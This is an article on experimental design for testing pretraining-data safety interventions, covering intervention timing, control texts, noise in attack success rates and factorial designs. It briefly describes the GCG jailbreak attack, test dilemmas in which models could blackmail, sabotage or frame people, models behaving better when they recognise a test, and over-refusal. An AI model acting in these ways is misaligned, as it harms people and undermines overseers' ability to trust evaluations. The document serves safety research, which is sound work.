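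Sam and colleagues ran the most complete study of timing, pretraining models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They introduced SafeLM's interventions at the beginning, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Before the interventions began, each model saw only safe text, so the "never" models trained on a fully filtered corpus. They ran one series with all the interventions and another with rephrasing and refusals but no tags.

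The best start time depended on the test and the decoding method. One test was GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request so that the model complies.

| Test | Best start, ordinary decoding | Best start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After benign fine-tuning | 20%, with 0% also doing well | 0% |
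| GCG attack | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Sam and colleagues suggest that SafeBeam needs a strong link between the tag and unsafe text, which a model builds up over a whole training run. They think that under ordinary decoding, a model may benefit from learning general language before it trains on the safety data. The GCG result doesn't fully fit this explanation, because SafeBeam worked best there with the later starts.

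Early starts did not harm general ability. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 37.2% for a start at 0%, 36.7% at 20%, 35.6% at 60% and 36.1% for never. Much of the difference came from TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, where scores fell from 12.7% for a start at 0% to about 6% for a start at 60% or never. Under ordinary decoding, models with early starts were also slightly more willing to answer harmless requests. With SafeBeam, they refused somewhat more often, but a larger share of their answers were helpful.

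Starting earlier also means more intervention data, as the researchers acknowledge. The four schedules gave models 600, 480, 240 and 0 billion tokens of the modified mixture. The researchers reply that safety was not monotonic in this amount, but an intermediate amount could still be best. Their reply also relies on the shape of a curve with four points, and the error bands on the ASRs seem to reflect repeated sampling from the same models, not repeated pretraining. A single unlucky run at 0% could therefore make a steady trend look as if it peaks in the middle.

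No experiment can vary the start time and nothing else. Let N be the total number of training tokens, s and e the fractions of training at which the intervention text starts and ends, and r its share of the mixture in between. The total dose is

D = r × (e − s) × N

A later start therefore requires a smaller dose, a higher concentration or a later end. Sam and colleagues kept the concentration r and the end point e the same and let the dose fall. Keeping the dose the same would require 2.5 times the concentration for a start at 60%. Keeping both the dose and the concentration the same would mean ending an early intervention early, which would give the model longer to forget it.

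To test whether the dose explains their result, researchers could start the intervention at 0% of pretraining with two fifths of the usual concentration, so that the total dose matches that of the 60% start. If the two models are equally safe, timing is probably unimportant. If the model with the later start is clearly safer, even after repeat runs, the dose can't be the reason.

Minder and colleagues came closer to holding the dose constant. They added short first-person reflections to about a tenth of the documents. In each reflection, an assistant comments on the document in light of a written set of values. They trained one model with 3 billion parameters on the reflections throughout pretraining, and another on the same reflections only in a final stage. The first model chose the risky option about 19 points less often in moral dilemmas about issues such as deception and power-seeking.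 The second model resisted jailbreaks as well as the first or slightly better. The best timing therefore depends on the outcome being measured as well as the decoding method.

That comparison is also confounded by the number of training steps. The late stage took 72,895 steps instead of about 25,000 because the reflections could not fill it efficiently. The extra steps probably don't explain the late model's worse choices in dilemmas, but they might explain its small advantage against jailbreaks.

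### Separating safety content from clean synthetic text

Rephrased documents, dialogues and articles are all fluent text written by a language model. Such text can help a small model regardless of what the text is about, and Sam and colleagues think it explains the good benchmark scores of their models that started early. A safety intervention might likewise work partly because its text is fluent or because it is written as dialogue. Testing this requires control text that matches the intervention in everything except the feature suspected of making the model safer.

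Minder and colleagues ran controls of this kind on models with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. When they replaced the reflections with short summaries of the documents, the model scored about the same as an ordinary one on a test of whether it follows the written values, so extra synthetic text was not enough. Reflections in the third person did no better, which suggests that the voice matters as well as the moral content. But every model got the same post-training, in which the answers used first-person reflections, so the third-person version may have failed because it didn't match those answers. Both controls slightly improved resistance to jailbreaks, so some of that benefit may not depend on first-person moral content.

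They also kept the reflections from changing what the model learned from the rest of each document. The model could not use a reflection when predicting the text after it, and that text kept the position numbers it would have had without the reflection.

For SafeLM's interventions, suitable controls might be:

| Intervention | Control of equal length | What the control rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Score-0 documents that the same model rewrites in the same formats | Genre, reading level and clean prose |
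| Refusal dialogues | Dialogues in which the assistant declines because it lacks information | Dialogue form and declining in general |
| Moral-education articles | Articles by the same model on subjects without a moral | Fluent expository text |
| Tags | A meaningless token at the same rate in randomly chosen documents | Interruptions to the text |

The control for refusals is the hardest to get right. Dialogues in which the assistant helpfully answers harmless questions would match the format, but they might also teach the model to comply, which would make refusals look more effective than they are. Running SafeBeam with the meaningless token from the tag control would also show how much of SafeBeam's benefit comes from beam search alone.

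### Which later steps stay fixed

Using the same later steps for every model can still favor one intervention, because the learning rate or post-training may suit it better than the others. Minder and colleagues gave all their models 300,000 conversations with answers written to suit the reflections. Just before this stage, the model with early reflections chose the risky option in dilemmas 2.8 percentage points less often than the ordinary model. Afterwards the gap was 18.2 points, though the two measurements used different prompts. When the models were instead trained on the same questions with their original answers, the early reflections brought little of this benefit.

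The 18-point effect is therefore the effect of the reflections when post-training suits them. A developer who plans to use an ordinary instruction-tuning set should expect a smaller one. It makes sense to put every pretrained model through both ordinary post-training and post-training adapted to the intervention. For SafeLM's tags, that means instruction-tuning both the tagged and untagged models twice, once with tagged examples and once without. Instruction tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, so these extra runs are a practical way to find out which of the two stages produces the effect.

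## Choosing safety measurements and estimating noise

The effect a developer finds also depends on how they test the models. A test can be so easy that every model passes it, or so small that chance decides which model looks safer.

### When to test

Maini and colleagues measured SafeLM's ASR at three stages:

| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after pretraining | 44% | 11% |
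| After safety instruction tuning | Near zero | Near zero |
| After benign fine-tuning | 38.8% | 20.0% without tags, or 8.3% with tags and SafeBeam |

A developer who tested only at the second stage would have concluded that the interventions had no effect. A harder test, such as the GCG attack, may show differences between the models at this stage without further training.

The gaps at the first and third stages measure different behavior. Base models don't follow instructions, so Maini and colleagues turned harmful requests into the openings of texts for the models to continue. They gave the later models ordinary requests from four public benchmarks. An intervention could make a model less likely to continue a harmful text without making it better at refusing a harmful request.

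Models that score similarly after instruction tuning can also respond differently to later training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained copies of a partly pretrained one-billion-parameter model on 500 million more tokens, using a different kind of text for each copy. One copy got web pages, and another, the safety model, got harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers. After identical instruction tuning, the web model refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety model 88.2%. The researchers then trained both to prefer the better of two answers, using general helpfulness data. The web model's refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points and the safety model's by 24.0.

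The same thing happened when they used reinforcement learning to teach the models to find greatest common divisors. The web model lost 16.9 points and the safety model lost 6.1. Both reached an accuracy of about 59%, so the safety model did not keep its refusals by learning less arithmetic. Comparing task accuracy matters in any safety test that uses benign fine-tuning, because a model that barely changes during fine-tuning will also lose little safety.

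It is best to test at all three stages and to choose the main one before seeing any results. For an open-weight model, the main stage should probably be the one after benign fine-tuning, since users will fine-tune the model. If the developer runs the model as a service and doesn't allow fine-tuning, the model's resistance to attacks after instruction tuning matters more.

### Over-refusal and general ability

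A model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero, so a safety study also needs to measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. Maini and colleagues tested this with 300 harmless requests that sound harmful, and used GPT-4o-mini to sort the responses into helpful answers, unhelpful answers, partial refusals and full refusals. They mention "modest impacts" on helpfulness in their introduction, but write in their results section that there seems to be no loss of helpfulness. With 300 requests, a refusal rate of 20% has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a modest loss.

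Sam and colleagues tested for unnecessary refusals using requests from the Alpaca dataset. Most of these requests do not sound harmful, so a model could pass the test and still refuse harmless requests that do, such as how to kill a computer process. For SafeBeam, they had to add a fifth category for answers that ended early because the model produced the harmfulness tag. A study that compares decoding methods should count these answers as refusals.

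The safety model of Lu and colleagues shows why over-refusal matters. Its refusal rate fell 3.1 points less than the web model's on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, but 13.5 points less on a set of harmless and borderline requests. Much of the refusal it kept was therefore a general tendency to refuse. The two models' answers also differed at most weakly in harmfulness, as rated by a classifier. But when the researchers repeated the experiment on another model family, the safety benefit appeared again and over-refusal was the same for both models, so the benefit doesn't have to come with more over-refusal.

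Measuring general ability requires tests on which the models do better than guessing. The web and safety models scored 25.8% and 25.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%. In the start-time study by Sam and colleagues, scores ranged from 19.7% to 22.9% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing gives 20%. An intervention can hardly lower scores like these, and averaging them with scores from other tests makes a real loss look smaller.

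### Tests kept separate from the training data

Training examples that resemble the test can improve the test score without making the model much safer elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used a test made of fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. This cut misconduct on the test from 22% to 15%, and to about 3% when the training answers also explained the ethical reasons. But training on these dilemmas did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits.

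Training on a much smaller dataset, in which the assistant advised users on their own ethical problems, gave equally good results on the dilemmas and better results on the audits. The experiment used both datasets to further train existing Claude models, so it did not test changes to initial pretraining. Still, refusal dialogues in pretraining could likewise raise a safety benchmark score without improving behavior as much elsewhere, if they cover the same kinds of request as the benchmark.

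A developer should first check the training data for test prompts. Lu and colleagues found that 196 of the 1,000 prompts they took from the BeaverTails benchmark overlapped with their safety text, 185 of them exactly, and removed them from their main results. This check misses test prompts that are new but involve the same kinds of harm as the training data. A developer could therefore also leave one category of harm, such as fraud, out of the refusal dialogues and see whether the model still refuses requests in that category. A developer who tries several settings, such as different tagging rates, should pick the best on one set of prompts and report its attack success rate on another.

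If the pretraining data included descriptions of a published test, a capable model might also recognize the test and behave better in it than elsewhere. The models Kutasov and colleagues used could not have learned about the dilemmas from their pretraining data, because Anthropic pretrained them before it published its first report on that test.

### Noise from prompts, answers and judges

If a developer repeated a whole study, the ASR would change because the prompts, the sampled answers, the judge's verdicts and the training run would all differ.

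Prompts are the easiest to deal with. For an ASR of p on n prompts, with one answer each, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 20% on 50 prompts, this is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 50) ≈ 0.057

or 5.7 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 31%. Agnihotri and colleagues tested each SafeLM checkpoint on 50 harmful prompts, which is enough to detect only large differences. Reducing the error to 2 points takes 400 prompts, and 1 point takes 1,600.

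This formula assumes that the prompts are independent, but many jailbreak collections reuse requests and templates across prompts. For example, one set of 1,212 prompts from the HarmBench benchmark combines 300 requests with 91 templates, so it contains less information than 1,212 independent prompts would.

Using the same prompts for every model makes comparisons more precise. Suppose model A complies with 10 of 50 requests and model B complies with 5, including 4 that A also complied with. The models then differ on only seven prompts, and the standard error of the 10-point gap is 5.1 points. With separate sets of prompts, it would be 7.1 points.

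Sampled answers vary because most decoding methods choose tokens partly at random. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (settings for how random the choice is). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got different verdicts across the 20 answers.

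Sampling several answers per prompt reduces this noise, but sampling more prompts usually helps more. Let V be the variance between prompts in their chance of success, W the average variance between answers to the same prompt, and m the number of answers per prompt. Then

standard error = √((V + W/m) / n)

Suppose that a tenth of prompts always succeed, a fifth succeed half the time and the rest always fail. The ASR is again 20%, with V = 0.11 and W = 0.05. With 50 prompts, sampling five answers per prompt instead of one reduces the standard error from 5.7 points to 4.9, and even unlimited answers would leave it at 4.7. Spreading the same 250 answers over 250 prompts would reduce it to 2.5 points.

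The judge also adds errors. Larsen had two language models, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, label the same set of about 35,000 answers as refusals, partial answers or compliance. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of the answers, but Llama labeled 5.6% as compliance and Claude 8.3%. Counting partial answers as successful attacks raises these rates to 13.0% and 19.6%. Claude also sometimes gave identical answers different labels. This happened for 9 of the 154 prompts to which one tested model had given the same answer five times.

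If a judge is equally strict with every model, much of its bias cancels out in comparisons. But a data intervention can change the style of a model's answers as well as their safety. Agnihotri and colleagues found that matching fixed phrases such as "I cannot" overcounts refusals when a helpful answer opens with a disclaimer. Training on rephrased text and moral-education articles may teach a model to write such disclaimers, and a phrase-matching judge would then overstate how much those interventions improve safety. Before relying on any judge, a developer should have people label a sample of answers from each configuration without knowing which model wrote them.

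### Noise from the training run

Two models trained on the same recipe can differ in safety because they started from different random weights or saw the data in a different order. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. It measures gender bias but not refusals. The bias scores varied a lot between runs, which the paper attributes to unreliable benchmarks rather than real differences. At the largest size, two of the ten runs had unusual accuracy and sudden jumps in training loss, so a developer with only one run could get an outlier without knowing it.

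Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured the variation in refusals. They used billion-parameter models pretrained on 25 data recipes, with three random seeds for each recipe. They put each model through the same safety post-training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which gave 150 models. They measured how often each model failed to refuse when given 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

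The data recipe explained 49% of the variance in this rate, the pretraining run 32% and the order of the post-training examples 19%. These shares are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70% for the recipe's share. Estimating a recipe's average rate from a single model gave a standard error of 3.44 points, about as large as the typical difference between recipes. Comparing two recipes using one model of each gave the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the averages of all six models per recipe.

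The difference between two single models would have a standard error of about 4.9 points. If SafeLM's training runs varied as much, the five-point rise in ASR from filtering and the 5.1-point fall from moral education would each be about one standard error, so either could easily be due to chance. The 10.2-point fall from rephrasing would be about two standard errors. This is only a rough guide, because SafeLM is larger, its tests were different and its developers measured it after benign fine-tuning. Chang and colleagues also used a judge that missed many refusals, so the error on their scale may not apply exactly to SafeLM.

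Giving every model the same random seed does not solve the problem. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, data and code, but on different hardware. They then measured how often each prompt succeeded against each model. These success rates had a correlation of 0.84 between models from the repeated runs, and between those models and the originals. This was barely above the 0.81 for models with different seeds, while two post-trained versions of one base model had a correlation of about 0.985. Small numerical differences between calculations seem enough to produce a noticeably different model.

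Fine-tuning adds noise too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on harmless data five times, with a different seed each time. In the most extreme case, the share of harmful requests a model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. Part of that range probably comes from randomness in sampling the answers. An attack success rate measured after benign fine-tuning, like SafeLM's, includes this noise as well as noise from pretraining.

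### What published error bars leave out

An error bar covers only the steps that the researchers repeated. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) spent several weeks building new datasets to improve a model's accuracy in Greek. The usual error bar for a test of that size, which reflects only the choice of questions, was ±3.4 points. When they repeated one fine-tuning run with different seeds, the scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a range of 7.7 points. Every difference between datasets that they had been trying to explain was smaller than that. Their study measured accuracy, not safety, but the same mistake is easy to make with an ASR.

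In the start-time study, Sam and colleagues describe their error bands as the standard deviation over "5 seeds". These are five sampled answers per prompt from a single model, so SafeBeam, whose output is deterministic, has no error band. Five separately pretrained models would have produced different scores even with SafeBeam. Some of their other graphs show how well a simple classifier can separate safe from unsafe text using a model's internal activations. The "5 training runs" in those graphs appear to be five trainings of the classifier.

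| Study | What the researchers repeated | What their error bars leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Sam and colleagues | Sampling of answers | All training |
| Fraser and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Pretraining |
| Lu and colleagues | Instruction tuning, later training and testing | The 500 million tokens that distinguish the models |
| Chang and colleagues, comparison of recipes | Pretraining and post-training | Little, for models of this size and type |

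The omission matters most for Lu and colleagues, because the 500 million tokens were their intervention. They did train a second safety model on a single pass through the safety text, and it kept its refusals about as well as the first. That result and the replication on another model family are better evidence against a lucky run than the error bars.

### How many runs to repeat

Repeating post-training alone takes little compute but removes only part of the noise. If the variance shares found by Chang and colleagues hold, even unlimited post-training runs on one base model would reduce the 3.44-point error to only about 2.7 points. Three pretraining runs with one round of post-training each reduced it to 1.99 points.

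Let σ be the standard deviation between models trained on the same recipe and Δ the difference that a developer wants to detect. For a 90% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each recipe needs about

2 × (3.24 × σ / Δ)²

models. With σ at 3.44 points, that is about ten models per recipe for a difference of five points and about three for ten points. These numbers are slightly too low, because the developer also has to estimate σ from a few runs. At SafeLM's scale, the twenty pretraining runs needed to detect a five-point effect would take about 100,000 GPU-hours, which is a strong reason to use a factorial design, where each model helps to estimate several effects at once.

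## Choosing which combinations to train

A developer may want to test several interventions with a limited number of pretraining runs. The simplest plans change one intervention at a time. Factorial designs change several at once in a balanced way, and usually give more information for the same number of runs.

### Adding or removing one intervention

In a one-change-at-a-time study, the developer trains a baseline model with no interventions, then one model for each intervention, with only that intervention applied. Comparing each model with the baseline shows what the intervention does on its own. In a leave-one-out ablation, the developer trains one model for each intervention, using the full recipe without that intervention. Comparing each model with one trained on the full recipe shows what the intervention adds when all the others are present.

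A developer with the resources for only one intervention needs to know what each does alone, while a developer who wants to drop an expensive step, such as rephrasing, from a full recipe needs the leave-one-out result. The two plans give the same estimate of each intervention's effect only if the interventions don't interact.

Interactions can be large. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) tested five OpenAI models on programming problems with 27 combinations of output format, persona and urgency in the prompt. For GPT-4o-mini, combining JSON output, an expert persona and moderate urgency lowered accuracy by 12.2 percentage points more than the sum of their separate effects. The GPT-4.1 models resisted this effect. The experiment varied prompts, not training data, but changes to training data could interact in the same way. The paper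 uses "main effect" to mean the effect of one change made on its own.

### A full factorial with three interventions

A full factorial design includes every combination of the factor levels. With three interventions there are eight: the baseline, three models with one intervention, three with two, and one with all three. A developer who did both kinds of ablation would train the same eight models, so in this case the full factorial requires no extra training runs.

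The example below uses rephrasing (P), refusal dialogues (R) and tags (T). The developer either drops or rephrases documents with safety scores of 1 to 3. Documents with scores of 4 and 5 stay in every corpus so that there are always documents to tag. All eight models have the same post-training and decoding. The attack success rates are invented.

| Configuration | P | R | T | P × R × T | Invented ASR |
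|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 40% |
| Rephrasing | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 30% |
| Refusals | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 26% |
| Rephrasing and refusals | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 22% |
| Tags | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 40% |
| Rephrasing and tags | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 26% |
| Refusals and tags | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 22% |
| All three | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 14% |

Here +1 means on and −1 means off. To find a main effect, take the average ASR of the four models with the intervention and subtract the average of the four without it:

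- Rephrasing: (30 + 22 + 26 + 14)/4 − (40 + 26 + 40 + 22)/4 = 23 − 32 = −9 points
- Refusals: (26 + 22 + 22 + 14)/4 − (40 + 30 + 40 + 26)/4 = 21 − 34 = −13 points
- Tags: (40 + 26 + 22 + 14)/4 − (40 + 30 + 26 + 22)/4 = 25.5 − 29.5 = −4 points

To find an interaction, compare an intervention's effect in two settings:

- Rephrasing and refusals: refusals cut the ASR by an average of 16 points without rephrasing and 10 points with it. The interaction is +6 points, meaning that the two overlap.
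- Rephrasing and tags: tags cut the ASR by 2 points without rephrasing and 6 points with it. The interaction is −4 points, meaning that the two reinforce each other.
- Refusals and tags: the figures happen to be the same, so this interaction is also −4 points.

The overlap between rephrasing and refusals could also depend on whether tags are present, which would be a three-way interaction. In this example, the overlap is 6 points with or without tags, so the three-way interaction is zero.

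The factorial also contains the results of both ablations:

| Intervention | Effect alone | Effect when added last | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −10 | −8 | −9 |
| Refusals | −14 | −12 | −13 |
| Tags | 0 | −8 | −4 |

A one-change-at-a-time study would suggest that tags are useless, while a leave-one-out study would suggest that they are as valuable as rephrasing. Each is correct about its own comparison, since the first adds tags alone to the baseline and the second removes them from the full combination.

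The three interactions nearly cancel out, so checking the total would not reveal them. The effects of each intervention on its own add up to −24 points, which predicts an ASR of 16% for the full recipe. The actual ASR is 14%, so a developer might conclude that the interventions hardly interact.

### The same results as an equation

Statistical software usually finds these effects by regression. With P, R and T each set to +1 or −1, the eight results fit this equation exactly:

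ASR = 27.5 − 4.5P − 6.5R − 2T + 1.5PR − PT − RT

The first number is the average of all eight rates. The coefficient of each single letter is half that intervention's main effect, because switching the intervention on raises its letter by two, from −1 to +1.

Box and Hunter (1961), in *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I*, give a general formula for calculating any effect from N runs:

effect = (2/N) × Σ zy

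Here y is a run's result and z is its +1 or −1 in the column for that effect. The column for an interaction is the product of the columns for its factors. This formula gives half the interaction as defined above, so the overlap of 6 points between rephrasing and refusals comes out as 3 points. Statisticians generally use this halved version, and a reader needs to check which version a study reports.

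The coding of the factors matters too. Many analysts use 0 for off and 1 for on, which turns the equation into

ASR = 40 − 10P − 14R + 0T + 6PR − 4PT − 4RT

The predictions are identical, but the coefficient of T is now the effect of tags when all the other factors are off. Someone who mistook it for a main effect would conclude that tags do nothing on average.

A main effect averages over settings that the developer may never use. To decide whether to keep tags in the full recipe, the developer needs their effect in that recipe, which is the main effect plus the halved interactions: −4 − 2 − 2 = −8 points.

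### How precise the effects are

A main effect in a two-level factorial is the difference between two averages, each taken over N/2 runs. If σ is again the standard deviation between runs of the same recipe, the variance of this difference is 2σ²/N + 2σ²/N, and the standard error is

2σ/√N

Suppose σ is 3 points, a little lower than the 3.44 that Chang and colleagues measured, and the developer has enough compute for 16 runs to test five interventions. In a factorial design, each main effect has a standard error of 2 × 3/√16 = 1.5 points. Testing one change at a time would split the 16 runs among six configurations (the baseline and one per intervention), or about 2.7 runs each. The standard error of each comparison would be 3 × √(2/2.67), or about 2.6 points. Giving the baseline six runs and the other configurations two each would reduce it only to 2.4.

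With a standard error of 1.5 points, the factorial has about a 90% chance of detecting a five-point effect. The one-change-at-a-time study has a standard error of 2.6 points, so an effect has to be about 8.4 points to have the same chance of being detected. That study would need 48 runs, divided equally among its configurations, to match the factorial's precision. Stat-Ease, which sells software for designing experiments, gives a similar comparison for three factors, in which changing one factor at a time takes 16 runs and a factorial takes 8.

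The factorial design is more efficient than the one-change-at-a-time study because every run helps estimate every effect. Half the models have rephrasing and half don't, and the same is true of refusals and tags. In the one-change-at-a-time study, a model with only refusals can't be used to estimate the effect of rephrasing.

Interactions are harder to measure than main effects. Half an interaction has the same standard error as a main effect, so the standard error of the whole interaction is twice as large, or 3 points with 16 runs. In the invented example with one model per configuration, N is 8 and the standard error of a main effect is 2.1 points. The effects of rephrasing and refusals would still be clear, but the 4-point effect of tags would be less than two standard errors, and the 6-point interaction would be about 1.4 standard errors.

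Using every run to estimate every effect also spreads errors. If a bug makes one of 16 results wrong by 16 points, every estimate shifts by two points. A developer should therefore check each model's data, training curves and sample answers before calculating the effects.

Other differences between runs, such as a change of hardware or software, should not be correlated with a factor. NIST's *Process Improvement*, an engineering guide from the US standards institute, recommends running the experiments in random order for this reason. If all the untagged models are trained first and the code changes before the tagged ones are trained, the measured effect of the tags will include the effect of the new code.

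### Training half the combinations

A full factorial design tests every combination of interventions, so each extra on-off intervention doubles the number of configurations, and five need 32. A fractional factorial design tests a balanced selection of them. This causes aliasing, where some effects follow the same pattern across the selected configurations and the experiment can only estimate their sum.

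A half of the three-factor example shows how serious this can be. Suppose the developer trains only the four configurations in which P × R × T is +1. These are the three models with a single intervention and the model with all three. Tags are on exactly when rephrasing and refusals are both on or both off, so the column for T is identical to the column for PR. The estimated effect of tags is

(40 + 14)/2 − (30 + 26)/2 = 27 − 28 = −1 point

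This is the main effect of tags, −4, plus the halved interaction between rephrasing and refusals, +3. The other half of the design subtracts the interaction instead:

| Intervention | Main effect from all eight runs | Estimate from the half with product +1 | Estimate from the half with product −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −9 | −11 | −7 |
| Refusals | −13 | −15 | −11 |
| Tags | −4 | −1 | −7 |

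Tags look almost useless in one half and as good as rephrasing in the other. Repeating the same four runs many times would make the estimates more precise but no closer to the true main effects.

The half of a five-factor design is much safer. Let M stand for moral-education articles and A for documents about well-behaved AI. The developer builds the half as follows:

1. Write out all 16 combinations of P, R, T and M.
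2. In each row, multiply the four values together and use the result as the setting for A.
3. Train the 16 resulting configurations.

In every row, P × R × T × M × A is +1. Statisticians write this as the *defining relation* I = PRTMA, where I is a column of +1s. Multiplying both sides by an effect gives its alias, since any letter multiplied by itself is +1. For example:

- P = RTMA, so the estimate for rephrasing includes the interaction of the other four interventions.
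- PR = TMA, so the estimate for the interaction of rephrasing and refusals includes the interaction of the other three.

Interactions among three or four factors are often small, though the 16 runs alone can't test this. If they are negligible, the design gives estimates of all five main effects and all ten two-factor interactions.

This half contains every configuration with one, three or five interventions switched on, so it includes the full recipe but not the baseline. The reverse is true of the other half, where the product is −1. With either half, a developer who wants to compare the full recipe directly with the baseline needs a 17th run.

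A design's *resolution* is the number of letters in the shortest term of its defining relation, written as a Roman numeral. A design with I = PRT has resolution III, and one with I = PRTMA has resolution V.

| Resolution | A main effect's estimate may include | A two-factor interaction's estimate may include | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | Two-factor interactions | Main effects and other two-factor interactions | Three factors in 4 runs |
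| IV | Three-factor interactions | Other two-factor interactions | Four factors in 8 runs |
| V | Four-factor interactions | Three-factor interactions | Five factors in 16 runs |

Prior knowledge can improve a design with lower resolution. NIST gives a 32-run, resolution IV design for eight factors. Fifteen of its 28 two-factor interactions share an estimate with another, but the 13 that involve the first or second factor do not. The developer should therefore assign those two positions to the interventions most likely to interact with others.

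A developer could instead use the 16 runs to train each of the eight three-factor configurations twice. The standard error would still be 1.5 points, so including two more interventions doesn't make the estimates less precise. However, the repeated three-factor design has no aliasing and provides an estimate of noise. The five-factor design uses all 16 results to estimate the average and 15 effects, leaving none to estimate noise.

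### Screening many candidates

A developer with a long list of possible interventions can use a screening design to pick out the few that matter. Box and Hunter describe designs that test up to 7 factors in 8 runs, or 15 in 16. To build the 7-factor version, the developer writes out the 8 combinations of three factors, then assigns the other four factors to the columns for the interactions among the first three.

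The design has resolution III. Even if interactions among three or more interventions are negligible, the estimate for each main effect includes three interactions between two interventions. This doesn't matter if only two of the seven interventions have any effect, because the eight runs contain each combination of those two twice. The developer doesn't need to know in advance which two.

Safety interventions may not fit this assumption well, since some, such as refusal dialogues and moral-education articles, could easily have overlapping effects. *Powerful Foldover Designs* (2025), a paper on screening experiments, warns that ignoring interactions can bias the main effects. Screening is a reasonable way to choose which interventions to study further, preferably with small models, but discarding one for good on this evidence is risky. In the four-run example, it would have meant discarding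 tags.

### Extra runs that separate aliased effects

A developer can train one fraction, look at the results and choose further runs to resolve whatever is unclear. The main options are:

- **Reverse every factor.** Train each configuration again with everything that was on switched off, and the reverse. Combining the two sets frees all main effects from two-factor interactions. In the three-factor example, this adds the missing half and gives the correct −4 for tags.
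- **Reverse one factor.** Repeat the fraction with only tags reversed, for example. This frees the main effect of tags, and every two-factor interaction involving tags, from other main effects and two-factor interactions.
- **Add a few chosen configurations.** An eight-run half of a four-factor design leaves the six two-factor interactions in three pairs. Three well-chosen extra runs can separate them if higher interactions are negligible, though the estimates will be imprecise.

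Statisticians call the first two options *foldover designs*. *Optimal Foldover Plans for Two-Level Fractional Factorial Designs* (Li and Lin, 2003) gives the best columns to reverse for designs with 16 and 32 runs.

Later runs may differ from earlier ones because of new software or hardware. The developer should repeat at least one configuration from the first set of runs in the second as a rough check for this.

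If the results favor a combination that was not in the original fraction, that combination is worth training too. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested four components of a coding agent by running eight of the 16 possible combinations. The main effects pointed to a combination of three components that was not among the eight, so it was added.

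### Combinations that are impossible or uninformative

Standard designs require that every level of each factor can be combined with every level of the others. Some data interventions, such as strict filtering and tagging, can't be combined. Leaving out the impossible combinations would unbalance the design and bring back some of the confounding it was meant to avoid.

The best solution is usually to choose one treatment for each score band instead of turning each treatment on or off separately. For example, the worst text can be dropped, kept, or kept and tagged. Combining these three options with the choices of whether to include rephrasing and whether to include refusals gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 configurations, all of which make sense.

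If some combinations remain impossible, software can find a *D-optimal design*. The developer lists the allowed configurations, the effects to estimate and the number of runs, and the software looks for the set of runs that minimizes the joint uncertainty about those effects. For the 12 configurations above, estimating the average, all main effects and all two-factor interactions takes at least 10 runs. The design is optimal only for the listed effects, and an interaction the developer left out can still bias their estimates.

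Some combinations can be run but give no information about interactions. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) describes a test of all eight combinations of three mechanisms that might let false information contaminate an AI system. Contamination was 0% in all four combinations that lacked one particular mechanism, so those runs could not show whether the other two interact. The same would happen in a safety study that measured ASR only at a stage when every model scores near zero. A small pilot can reveal this problem before the developer runs the full design.

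### A worked case: five changes to a small model

*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) used the 16-run half of a five-factor design to study changes to a model's architecture and optimizer, the algorithm that updates its weights. All the models were trained on web text from the same corpus, and the study measured validation loss, the error in predicting text not used for training. It therefore didn't test data interventions or safety, but it is still a useful example of how to run and read such a design.

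The models had about 51 million active parameters, meaning parameters in use for any one token, and each trained on about 300 million tokens. The five changes were:

- *Experts:* most layers contain many small subnetworks, and each token uses only a few of them.
- *Muon:* a newer optimizer replaces the usual one for most of the weights.
- *Hybrid:* six of the eight attention layers, which let a model draw on earlier text, give way to a different kind of memory called Gated DeltaNet.
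- *Normalization:* extra steps rescale the signals inside the model.
- *Gate:* a learned control adjusts the output of each attention layer. Other layers become narrower to keep the number of active parameters about the same.

Sengupta trained each of the 16 configurations with two random seeds, making 32 runs. These are the main effects on loss, where lower is better:

| Change | First seed | Second seed | Average |
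|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | −0.0964 | −0.1001 | −0.0983 |
| Muon | −0.0486 | −0.0526 | −0.0506 |
| Hybrid | −0.0369 | −0.0361 | −0.0365 |
| Normalization | −0.0190 | −0.0198 | −0.0194 |
| Gate | +0.0021 | +0.0015 | +0.0018 |

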